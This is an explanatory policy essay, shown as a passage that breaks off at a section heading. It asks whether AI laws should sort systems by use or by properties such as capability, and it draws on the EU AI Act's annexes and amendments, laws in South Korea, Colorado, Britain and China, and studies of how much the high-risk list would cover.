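# Should AI Rules Sort Systems by Use or by Underlying Properties?

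## What does it mean to sort AI by use or by property?

Most software does little damage and regulators have few staff, so laws on artificial intelligence usually include a test for which systems officials and companies must examine closely. Many of these laws sort systems by use, such as hiring, credit or policing. Another approach sorts them by properties that can appear in any line of work: how much the system can do, who knows how it works, and whether anyone could undo the damage if it failed. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) summarizes the main contrast as "what it is used for" against "what it can do".

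### One model, three products

Suppose a company trains a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text. Three other firms buy access to this same model, and each builds a product on it. One sells a writing aid that tidies up emails. Another sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The third sells a companion, an invented character that people talk to.

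Under a rule that sorts by use, these are three separate systems, and each may be treated differently. The CV screener is used for recruitment, which the EU AI Act, for example, lists as a high-risk use, subject to the Act's full set of duties. The writing aid belongs to no sensitive category. The companion's treatment depends on whether legislators had companions in mind when they drew up the list. A rule that sorts by capability instead examines the one model behind all three products, to find out what it can do for someone who sets out to misuse it, such as break into a bank's computers or talk a stranger out of their savings. If the results were worrying, the concern would apply to all three products, including the writing aid.

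Each method misses some risks. Tests of the underlying model alone will not show whether the CV screener gives lower scores to applicants who took time off to raise children, because that depends on the vendor's instructions and on how employers use the scores. Sorting by use misses the writing aid, even though a determined user might get it to do much more than write emails.

A capability rule could also apply to more than one thing, so it has to specify whether it covers the model or the finished product. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that developers now combine several models with other software, and that what the result can do depends increasingly on that software and on the computing power available when it runs. They would rather have the law target large developers than models or uses.

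The European Commission built its 2021 draft of the AI Act around the purpose of each system. After ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, legislators had to fit tools with many shifting purposes into a scheme meant for tools with narrow purposes, according to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a record of AI policies.

### Providers, purposes and properties

A use category is a class of systems that a law defines by the purpose or sector they serve, such as recruitment or credit scoring. To apply one, officials need to know who is responsible for a system and what it is for. The AI Act has terms for both, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in the course of its work. In the example, the firm that sells the CV screener is a provider, and the employer who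 ranks applicants with it is a deployer. The company that trained the underlying model is also a provider, because it supplies what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and which others can build into many products.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, as stated in the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under a use rule, a company's description of its product therefore largely determines how much scrutiny the product gets. An employer who pastes CVs into the writing aid and asks for a ranking is using it outside its intended purpose. The Act calls such a departure "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the provider should have expected it.

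A structural property is a feature that can be present in any use. Three matter here.

Capability means what a system can do when someone tries to make it do so, whatever its seller advertises. The attempt matters because a product may refuse a request at first but comply if the user persists. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, likewise defined dangerous models to include those whose developers had added safeguards against the dangerous uses. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces the definition.

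Information asymmetry means that one party knows much more than another about how a system works or fails. The vendor of the CV screener may know that it handles foreign qualifications badly. The employer may not, and the applicant may not even know that a machine read the CV.

Irreversibility is the degree to which people cannot undo a harm, or the release that led to it, without unacceptable expense or disruption. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies, whereas a person can reread a rejected CV. Irreversibility can also develop slowly. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes how market dominance and institutional routine can make an arrangement very difficult to change, so that a rule that would have worked early may come too late.

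### What the rules are trying to measure

All of these features matter because of their connection with risk. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of two quantities, the probability that harm will occur and how severe the harm would be. It gives no formula, and Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show how much turns on the choice of one. The simplest is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible event by its severity and adds up the results:

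Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is an event, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. A 30% chance of losing 1,000, with no loss otherwise, gives an expected loss of 300. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 300 million gives the same figure, but few people would want a regulator to treat the two alike. Gasiola and colleagues therefore describe a "severity-first" alternative, in which the regulator first identifies the systems whose failure would be grave and then estimates how likely failure is. They argue that the AI Act implicitly follows this order. Starting with probability instead would put a different set of systems in the top class.

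Probability is also ambiguous, because it can be measured per conversation or per year. Suppose one conversation in a million with the companion does someone serious harm. The product is very safe per conversation, but if users hold ten million conversations a year, it will do serious harm about ten times a year. Both descriptions are accurate, and a provider who assesses its own product has a reason to prefer the first. Gasiola and colleagues call such practices "risk hacking". In their sharpest example, a provider who estimates probability only from observed cases, and has observed none, reports a probability of zero. This rewards providers for keeping few records, which makes them partly responsible for the information asymmetry.

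### Why every legal trigger is a proxy

Nobody can observe a risk directly before the harm occurs, so legislators use a proxy, something observable that tends to accompany the risk. A driver's age, for example, is a proxy for responsible driving. Some AI laws use a compute threshold, a trigger set at a given amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), because models trained with more computation tend to be able to do more. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise that threshold at length but do not object to proxies in general: "The law uses proxies all the time".

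A proxy can also stand in for another proxy. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. LawAI warns that definitions with several such layers can easily stop serving their original purpose. Use categories have the same problem, though critics of compute thresholds mention it less often. The provider's stated purpose is a proxy for what customers do with the product, which is a proxy for the harm that may follow.

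The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why this way of making law is bound to fit some cases badly. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it gives the wrong result. Suppose a restaurant puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign to spare diners a nuisance. The sign keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, which would bother nobody. This is over-inclusion, where a rule covers harmless cases. The sign also doesn't keep out a customer's pig or bear. This is under-inclusion, where a rule leaves out harmful cases. A waiter who ignored the sign and judged each animal on its manners would avoid both errors, but the restaurant would then be relying on the waiter's judgement instead of a rule.

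Schauer treats the two methods as ends of a continuum. He adds that larger categories are more likely to fit badly than smaller ones, which is a reason to be wary of a category as wide as "employment". He also suggests, with some hesitation, that one of the two errors is easier to repair than the other. An official who lets in the guide dog seems to assert less authority than one who throws out the bear, which no rule mentions. If the same is true of AI law, officials will find it easier to exempt a harmless system that is on the list than to regulate a harmful one that is not.

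Judith Wagner DeCew's review of Schauer's book on rules stresses that, on his account, rules are not defective merely because they are over- or under-inclusive; counter-examples raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it. The answer depends partly on cost. Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people must do, from standards, which leave an official to judge the conduct afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive safely is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also likelier to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires of them. Rules will therefore appeal to a regulator facing thousands of AI systems and to a small company that cannot afford much legal advice.

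Sorting by use and sorting by property can each take the form of a rule or a standard. A law that covers "systems that rank job applicants" sorts by use with a fairly precise rule, while one that covers "systems that affect important decisions in people's lives" is closer to a standard. The AI Act uses both forms to sort by property. It sets a broad test of whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Kaplow separates the question of timing from the question of detail for much the same reason. Legislators can write a crude rule or a detailed one, so a bad fit may only mean that they chose a crude one.

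A proxy can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive because of gaming or because of a misfire. Gaming is when a company changes a product's form, label or paperwork to get lighter treatment without making it any safer. In banking this is called regulatory arbitrage. A misfire is when nobody is evading the rule but the category fits the risk badly. Both can happen with a compute threshold. A developer might game it by counting training computation in whatever way keeps the total just under the line. The threshold might also misfire because researchers find more efficient methods, so that dangerous models can be trained with less computation than the rule covers. The rule is under-inclusive in both cases, but auditing can help only with the gaming.

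Schuett found that neither kind of definition met these tests. Schuett judged definitions based on capabilities over-inclusive, because a vending machine and an industrial robot can both move physical objects but only the robot is likely to injure someone. Schuett also judged them under-inclusive, because a capability causes harm only in combination with something else. Schuett called definitions based on applications under-inclusive too, because systems in the same application do not all pose the same risk. This seems closer to over-inclusion. A clearer example of under-inclusion is a harmful system whose use nobody thought to list. Schuett preferred to combine elements, for example by covering facial recognition only where the police use it and only where it relies on a particular technique.

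Legislators have begun to write mixed provisions like this. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to ban systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if such images are the system's intended purpose. However it markets the system, a provider also breaks the ban if the system's design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and repeatable outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

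### Counting misallocated scrutiny

A rule can be over- and under-inclusive at once. When the same staff handle everything it covers, the two errors can combine as misallocation, where low-risk systems take up scrutiny and higher-risk systems receive less. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that compute thresholds that cover too many models could draw regulators away from the most worrying risks, in a field where governments have little technical expertise to spare.

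Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems, 50 of which will do serious harm, and nobody can tell beforehand which 50. The regulator can review 200 systems and chooses them using a list of uses. If 20 of those 200 are harmful, the regulator catches 40% of the harmful systems and spends 180 reviews on harmless ones.

Only 30 of the 180 reviews of harmless systems were avoidable. The country has just 50 harmful systems, so even a perfect list of 200 would include 150 harmless ones. The 30 avoidable reviews match the 30 harmful systems that nobody reviewed. The list still caught 40% of the harmful systems, twice as many as a random selection of 200 systems, which would catch 10 of the 50 on average, or 20%.

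Then providers relabel half of the 20 harmful systems as products for uses that are not on the list, and harmless systems take their places. The regulator still carries out 200 reviews but now catches only 10 harmful systems, or 20%, which is no better than drawing systems from a hat. The regulator may not notice the change from its own figures, because the number of reviews is the same.

A rule based on structural properties has to beat these figures after its own errors are counted. Such a rule might put 40 of the harmful 50 among its 200 if every measurement were right. If faulty tests lose a quarter of those 40, 30 remain. If providers then game the tests and get a third of those off the list, 20 remain. That is 40% of the harmful 50, well ahead of the use list after relabelling and level with the use list before it. The fair comparison is between the two rules after gaming, and a property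 rule with weaker tests could easily lose.

The example makes two simplifications that may be misleading. It treats all 50 harmful systems as equal, but a rule that caught only 15 might be better if those 15 included the few capable of causing a catastrophe. It also assumes that a review takes the same amount of work under either rule. Reading a provider's statement of purpose takes an afternoon, while finding out what a determined user could do with a system may take a team of specialists several weeks. If sorting by property doubled the work per review, the regulator could review only 100 systems instead of 200, and would need to find 20 harmful ones among them to match the original use list.

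## How do AI laws sort systems today, and why mostly by use?

The EU AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to sort AI by use, though one part sorts by capability. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. For most systems, legislators judged risk by how the system is used.

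### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans outright: harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, recognising emotions in workplaces and schools, inferring certain protected characteristics from biometric data, live biometric identification by police in public places, and generating child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

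Nearly all of these bans depend on how someone uses a system. An employer may not use software that reads emotions from its workers' faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use the same software to learn whether customers like its window display, but it then counts as high-risk.

The Act has two ways of classifying an AI system as high-risk, one of which is based on product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on particular products. *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives toys, radio equipment and medical devices as examples. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale.

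The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, narrowed this route. It excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that guesses which floor an empty lift should wait on is excluded unless its failure could hurt someone. The amendment also took machinery out of the main scheme. Makers of machines with AI in them will instead follow the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028.

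The other route is a list of uses in eight areas, which the EU AI Act's *Annex III* sets out.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital networks, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education | Admissions; marking; watching for cheating in exams |
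| Employment | Recruitment; promotion and dismissal; monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scoring; pricing life and health insurance; ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors; weighing evidence; estimating the risk that someone will reoffend |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications; assessing the risk that a traveller poses |
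| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to research and apply the law; influencing how people vote |

The listed uses are much narrower than the names of the areas. The list includes credit scoring but not fraud detection, and identifying a stranger in a crowd but not checking that a traveller is the person in the passport. It also includes software that tries to sway voters, but not software that plans a campaign's deliveries.

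The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply both routes. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its account of the guidelines that human involvement does not change a system's classification. A CV screener is in the listed category even if a recruiter reads every ranking before acting on it, although the Act exempts systems that play only a minor part. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their training data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and assess the system against the Act's requirements before they sell it.

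A lighter set of duties requires openness with the public. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These transparency duties depend on what a system does, such as hold a conversation or produce a picture, and mostly not on the sector where it does it. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on the duties on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began to apply.

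The Act sets separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. They must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by a compute threshold, must also test for large-scale risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

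The Act therefore treats the CV screener, the companion and the writing aid very differently. The CV screener falls under employment, which is a listed use. The companion's provider has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and would break the law if the companion manipulated them in a seriously harmful way, but companionship is not a listed use. The writing aid's provider has almost no duties, because the Act exempts tools that help with standard editing from the marking rule. The developer of the underlying model has its own duties whatever the other three firms sell.

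### Which parts apply in December 2026

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they stand after the July amendment.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, bans and transparency |
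| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; the marking duty for generators already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

The original dates for the last two rows were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Legislators postponed them mainly because companies still lacked technical standards on how to comply. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

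As of December 2026, the EU can enforce its capability-based rules for models, but its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, is not yet binding, so there are no enforcement records to show whether it covers the right systems. The delay is weak evidence against use categories, because the missing standards concern how to carry out the duties, and a law that classified high-risk systems by their properties would have needed similar standards.

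The list will also take effect gradually, because a high-risk system on the market before the deadline is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Under the European Union's amendment, if a single unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A CV screener launched in 2026 could still be exempt in 2029 if its maker had not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

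### The properties behind the list of uses

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses, but the Commission must consider more than the use itself when deciding whether a new one is risky enough to add. *Article 7* gives eleven factors for it to weigh.

| Factor in Article 7(2) | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| (a) Purpose | What the provider intends the system for |
| (b) Extent of use | How widely people use it or are likely to |
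| (c) Data | How much data it processes and of what kind, especially sensitive personal data |
| (d) Autonomy | How far it acts by itself, and whether a person can override it |
| (e) Record | Harm it has already caused, or serious concerns about harm |
| (f) Extent of harm | How intense the harm could be, and how many people or which groups it could affect |
| (g) Dependence | Whether people can realistically opt out of the result |
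| (h) Imbalance | Whether the deployer has more power, or the people affected are vulnerable, for instance because of status, knowledge, money or age |
| (i) Reversibility | How easily someone can correct or reverse the result |
| (j) Benefit | How large and how likely the benefits are |
| (k) Existing law | Whether EU law already offers redress or prevents the risk |

Only factor (a) is about purpose. Autonomy, imbalance and reversibility loosely resemble the three structural properties. A spam filter acts autonomously but can do very little, while a very capable model may only give advice. The imbalance of knowledge in factor (h) is between the deployer and the people affected, so it would include an applicant who doesn't know how the employer's screener works, but not obviously an employer whose vendor has concealed a defect. Reversibility is the closest match, and the Act presumes that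 harm to health, safety or fundamental rights is not easy to reverse.

The use list therefore records officials' judgements about the properties of each use. Officials make this difficult assessment once, and thousands of companies then only have to check whether their own use is listed. This saves a lot of work, but a system with the same properties as a listed use goes unexamined if its own use is unlisted, until someone updates the list.

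Article 7(1)(a) limits the updates. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed. Software that screens tenants for landlords is not listed, but the Commission could probably add it, because renting a home is plausibly one of the "essential private services" in the fifth area. The Commission could not add AI companions, because none of the eight areas covers companionship, even though a companion for lonely teenagers might rank high on factors such as vulnerability and lasting harm. To add companions, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to amend the Act, as they did in 2026 to ban the generation of sexual images.

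The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses within the eight areas, but an addition takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. It can also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, as long as doing so does not reduce people's overall protection.

### South Korea, Colorado, Britain and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act sorts systems by both use and capability. It took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*) and covers high-impact AI, high-performance AI and generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). High-impact AI is a use category that includes health care, hiring, lending and drinking water. High-performance AI is a capability category for models trained with very large amounts of computation. Generative AI is subject to transparency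 duties. A system that is both high-impact and high-performance has to meet both sets of requirements (Stimson Center, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). The government has deferred fines, which can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), for a one-year grace period (Park, 2026).

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) confirms that the date still stood on 20 November. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person. The National Law Review's *Colorado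 Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas as employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, education and essential government services.

These areas overlap heavily with Annex III, but Colorado applies them differently. The EU classifies a system by the purpose its provider has stated, while Colorado looks at the part the system played in an actual decision. If an employer ranks applicants with a general chatbot, its classification depends largely on how it was marketed in the EU, but much less so in Colorado, although the Colorado law excludes some natural-language tools.

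Britain has mostly relied on its existing regulators. In its 2023 white paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*, the government set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to contest decisions, and asked each regulator to apply them in its own field. The principles had no statutory force. The government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Britain's approach sorts systems by sector more thoroughly than the AI Act does, because each regulator decides which systems deserve attention.

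China has regulated AI mainly through separate measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative services. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people have extra duties, such as filing details of their algorithms with the authorities. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, guidance from September 2025, proposes a more general scheme that grades risk by the scenario in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. The scenario is a use category, and the level of intelligence is close to capability. Scale is neither, but it affects how often harm occurs, as in the earlier comparison of risk per conversation with risk per year.

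All of these governments except Britain's have combined use with some other test, and even British ministers proposed one for the most powerful models. The laws still treat most ordinary products according to their use, and legislators have four good reasons for this. Each reason is weaker for general-purpose systems and for agents, which are programs that use other software to carry out tasks on their own.

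### Harm depends on context

How much harm a flaw in a system does depends largely on how the system is used. Suppose a model misreads 2% of the documents it receives. In a writing aid, this spoils 20 emails in every thousand, and users notice and correct most of them. In a benefits office, the same model with the same error rate can leave 20 families in every thousand without money for rent. A law that ignored use would therefore leave out much of what determines the severity of harm.

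Context also determines which precautions are worth taking. A CV screener needs to be tested on how it treats career breaks and foreign degrees, while a safety system in a power station needs to be tested on what happens when a sensor fails. A single rule covering both systems because they had the same capabilities would have to be too general to help the engineers working on either one.

This is a strong argument for looking at use, but not necessarily at the use on the day of sale. Suppose an employer tells an agent to clear the company's recruitment inbox. The agent answers questions, books interviews and, to save time, decides which applicants get a prompt reply. It has begun to rank candidates, although neither its provider nor the employer described it as a recruitment tool. The harm still depends on the context, but that context arose during the task. Colorado's test of actual influence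 fits this case better than the EU's test of stated purpose.

Neither test helps much against deliberate misuse. When a criminal uses the writing aid to compose fraudulent messages, the criminal's own plan is the context that makes it dangerous. The fraud's success may depend mostly on the model's capability to write persuasively.

### Companies can tell whether the law covers them

A small firm that sells CV-ranking software can read Annex III in a few minutes and see that it lists recruitment. The firm needs no laboratory tests and can check before it spends money on development. If it replaces simple statistics with a language model, the answer stays the same because the software is still used for recruitment. Kaplow linked this kind of cheap certainty to compliance. A firm that had to establish everything its model could do before it knew which law applied would spend far more.

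Colorado's approach gives up some of this certainty. In August 2026 the state's attorney general was still asking whether to set a low or a high bar for the influence that brings a tool within the law, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). In October the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to a presumption of influence in the draft rules in its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). It also complained that final rules would arrive only shortly before the January deadline, and that a promise to pursue only "egregious and intentional violations" did not define them. A lobby has reasons to exaggerate such difficulties. Still, a test of actual use fits the harm better but is harder to apply in advance, because a vendor cannot know from its own documents how heavily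 each customer will rely on a score.

The EU's test is much clearer for a CV screener than for a general assistant. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that a general assistant's user, not its provider, defines its purpose, and that the user may therefore take on a provider's duties by choosing a high-risk use. The European Commission's draft guidelines give more responsibility to the original provider. If a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it.

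The two positions are sometimes compatible. If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, an employer who turns the assistant into a CV screener changes its purpose and legally becomes its provider. But the employer did not train the model and may know little about its faults. The European Union's July amendment requires the original provider to help the new one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for tests. It waives this duty if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. This exception gives the original provider certainty, but it can leave the employer with all of a provider's duties and no right to the information needed to meet them.

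Agents add another difficulty because they work in combination. Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that when several systems feed a decision, such as agents that collect data for a program that decides, the draft guidelines count the whole combination as one system. This sensibly prevents anyone from treating each harmless-looking part alone, but it works best when somebody has planned the combination. If an agent chooses its own tools and helpers during a task, no company has described the combination beforehand, and the supplier of one helper may never learn that its output was used in a loan decision.

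### Sector regulators know the work

Banking supervisors know the mistakes lenders make, and medical regulators know how devices fail in hospitals. They have inspectors, complaint records and legal powers, and the firms they supervise already report to them. A new AI authority would need years to acquire the same knowledge in each field. British ministers based their scheme on this reasoning. EU legislators followed it too when they moved machinery out of the AI Act's main scheme, partly so that manufacturers would not have to comply with two overlapping laws.

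The argument rests on the assumption that judging a system mainly requires knowledge of its sector. This is largely true for a credit model built from a bank's own repayment data. But if lenders, hospitals and schools all use the same general-purpose model, each sector's regulator would have to examine it, probably without enough specialists to do it well. A fault that appeared in all three sectors might look like a local problem to each regulator.

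The EU partly conceded this in its July amendment, which gives the AI Office, a body within the Commission, exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both the model and the system. There are exceptions for some areas that sector authorities supervise. If the developer of the model behind the CV screener started selling its own screener, the AI Office would generally supervise it, while a national authority would still supervise an independent firm's screener built on the same model and sold for the same purpose.

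The amendment also sorts the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems, both by use and by underlying properties. One group of codes covers the products a body may assess, such as toys or medical devices. Another covers the technologies it has expertise in, with separate codes for systems that process text, sound, and images or video. Agents come under a residual code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. Legislators evidently thought that an assessor could be an expert in toys without understanding language models. This supports shared supervision more than it supports removing the toy experts, who still know how young children use toys.

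### People can contest a named use

A rejected applicant can understand and act on the statement "a computer ranked your application". Colorado will require deployers to tell people before using covered technology for a consequential decision. If the result is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language, 葉 reports. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most Annex III systems.

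Laws that name uses are also easier for the public to debate. People can argue about whether the police should have automated lie detectors without knowing how to train a model. Few could argue about a compute threshold or a score on a cybersecurity test, so a law based on such measures would leave more of the decision to specialists and the companies that employ them.

These rights depend on someone knowing that the system was used. When a recruiter privately pastes CVs into the writing aid, the employer may not know, and no notice goes out. An agent that sorts an inbox creates the same problem on a larger scale, unless it logs what it does and someone reads the log. Better logs would fix much of this, because the process still ends in a decision about a person.

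In other cases there is no such decision. A teenager who becomes dependent on an AI companion has not been refused anything, so there is no decision to explain or reverse. Someone who loses their savings to a scam message written with the writing aid was never the provider's customer, never applied for anything, and would have no reason to suspect that an AI system was involved.

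## Do use categories put scrutiny where the harm is?

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is not yet in force, so researchers have had to judge it by indirect evidence. Some have counted the products the list would cover or interviewed the companies that make them. Others have started from reported harm and asked which systems caused it.

### How many products the list would cover

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of 628 German start-ups, is the largest check on this estimate so far. The institute could not classify 69 of the start-ups. It rated 142 (25.4%) of the other 559 as high-risk, 147 as having only transparency duties, and 270 as low-risk. It found no banned systems.

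The institute used a language model with web search to collect descriptions of what each firm sells, which produced 2,451 use cases. Five language models then classified each use case by majority vote, and human reviewers checked the results. The models put 197 firms in the high-risk class. The reviewers moved 55 of these to a lower class and added no firms to the high-risk class. The models had the Act's criteria in their instructions but still applied the list much more broadly than the reviewers did.

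The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German start-ups. But the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted firms. It classed each firm by its riskiest use case, so a start-up with a harmless document summariser and a high-risk medical tool counts as one high-risk firm.

The difference could account for the whole gap. The start-ups had about four use cases each, so the 559 that the institute classified had roughly 2,180 in total. If each of the 142 high-risk firms had a single high-risk use case, 6.5% of use cases would be high-risk. If everything those firms sold was high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, and the Commission's range covers a good part of that interval.

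The share of applications indicates how many systems the authorities will have to supervise, and the share of firms indicates how many companies will have to pay for compliance. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product. The median start-up in the institute's sample had raised a total of €1.4 million to €2.4 million, depending on its risk class, so this cost could be serious even for a firm with only one high-risk product out of four.

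The 25.4% may also be too high, because the institute did not consider the exemptions for systems that play only a minor part in a decision. Even a large high-risk class is not necessarily over-inclusive. The institute compared products with the text of the law and did not measure harm. If a quarter of start-ups sold products that could seriously harm people, a high-risk class of that size would be about right. Showing that the list is over-inclusive requires finding systems on it that pose little risk.

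### Low-risk systems on the list

In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm describes a maths teacher who builds a small tool over a weekend to set homework based on pupils' results in a Friday quiz. Grimm, who is not a lawyer, built a version in 20 minutes and argues that it would be high-risk because Annex III lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including those that use the results to steer learning. The teacher would then need a risk management system, data controls and an entry in an EU database.

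If an AI system helped to write the tool in this example but the tool contains no AI itself, it would probably fall outside the Act. If the tool does use AI, the example shows a weakness of the list. The worst likely result in one classroom is a week of homework that is too easy, while a commercial platform that steered the studies of a million children could do far more damage. The Commission must consider how widely people use a type of system before adding it to the list, but the list itself puts both tools under the same use.

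Use categories work better for some of the start-ups that the institute found hard to classify. Software that predicts when a machine will break down may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which is part of the electricity supply. Software that plans shifts may be low-risk if it relies on forecasts of customer numbers, but high-risk if it relies on the characteristics of individual workers. In both examples the technology is nearly identical, and most of the difference in possible harm comes from the use. The institute could not classify a motion-capture product because its website did not show whether it could identify the people it filmed. Officials would have to find out whether it had that capability before they could apply the use category.

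Legal critics of the Act complain more broadly that nobody has shown why these eight areas belong on the list and others do not. The Commission relied heavily on a public consultation and acknowledged that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the Council then added entries during negotiations, with little explanation. Article 7 gives the Commission factors to weigh when it changes the list, but no official document explains how anyone applied such factors to the original list. The critics also object that the Act classifies typical uses in advance, without assessing the risk of each system.

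The complaint about evidence is fair, but it does not show that the list is wrong. Legislators can choose sensible areas for poorly documented reasons, and in 2021 they had few records of AI incidents. The complaint about individual assessment is an objection to having a rule at all. Case-by-case assessment might spare the maths teacher, but it would also leave thousands of firms unsure of their legal position until an official had examined their product.

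Firms already report much uncertainty under the list. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations. They chose participants for variety, so the interviews show what kinds of problems occur but not how common each one is. Most participants supported grading systems by risk, but companies complained that the risk depends on what a customer does with a product, which the developer often cannot foresee. Some companies said they limited or avoided high-risk systems even when this meant losing business.

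One interviewee described customers who might want a camera to watch a worker's face and stop a machine, but who did not know whether EU law allowed it. The safety exception to the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work may well cover such a system. If customers give up the idea because they are unsure, the ban has discouraged a precaution that the exception was written to permit.

The interviews also revealed that some scrutiny is wasted through duplication. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the assessment required by the Act overlapped with existing German rules on how banks manage risk. A faulty credit model can do serious harm, but a second examination of the same model may find little that the first one missed. Hacker and colleagues would therefore take credit scoring and insurance out of Annex III and add any missing safeguards, such as human oversight, to financial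 law. They would also move employment into a separate law, although they consider the risks of AI at work significant. N26 has an obvious interest in fewer assessments, and the German AI Association supported the study. Still, the proposal would change which law applies to these uses and does not suggest that legislators were wrong to worry about them.

### Where the reported incidents are

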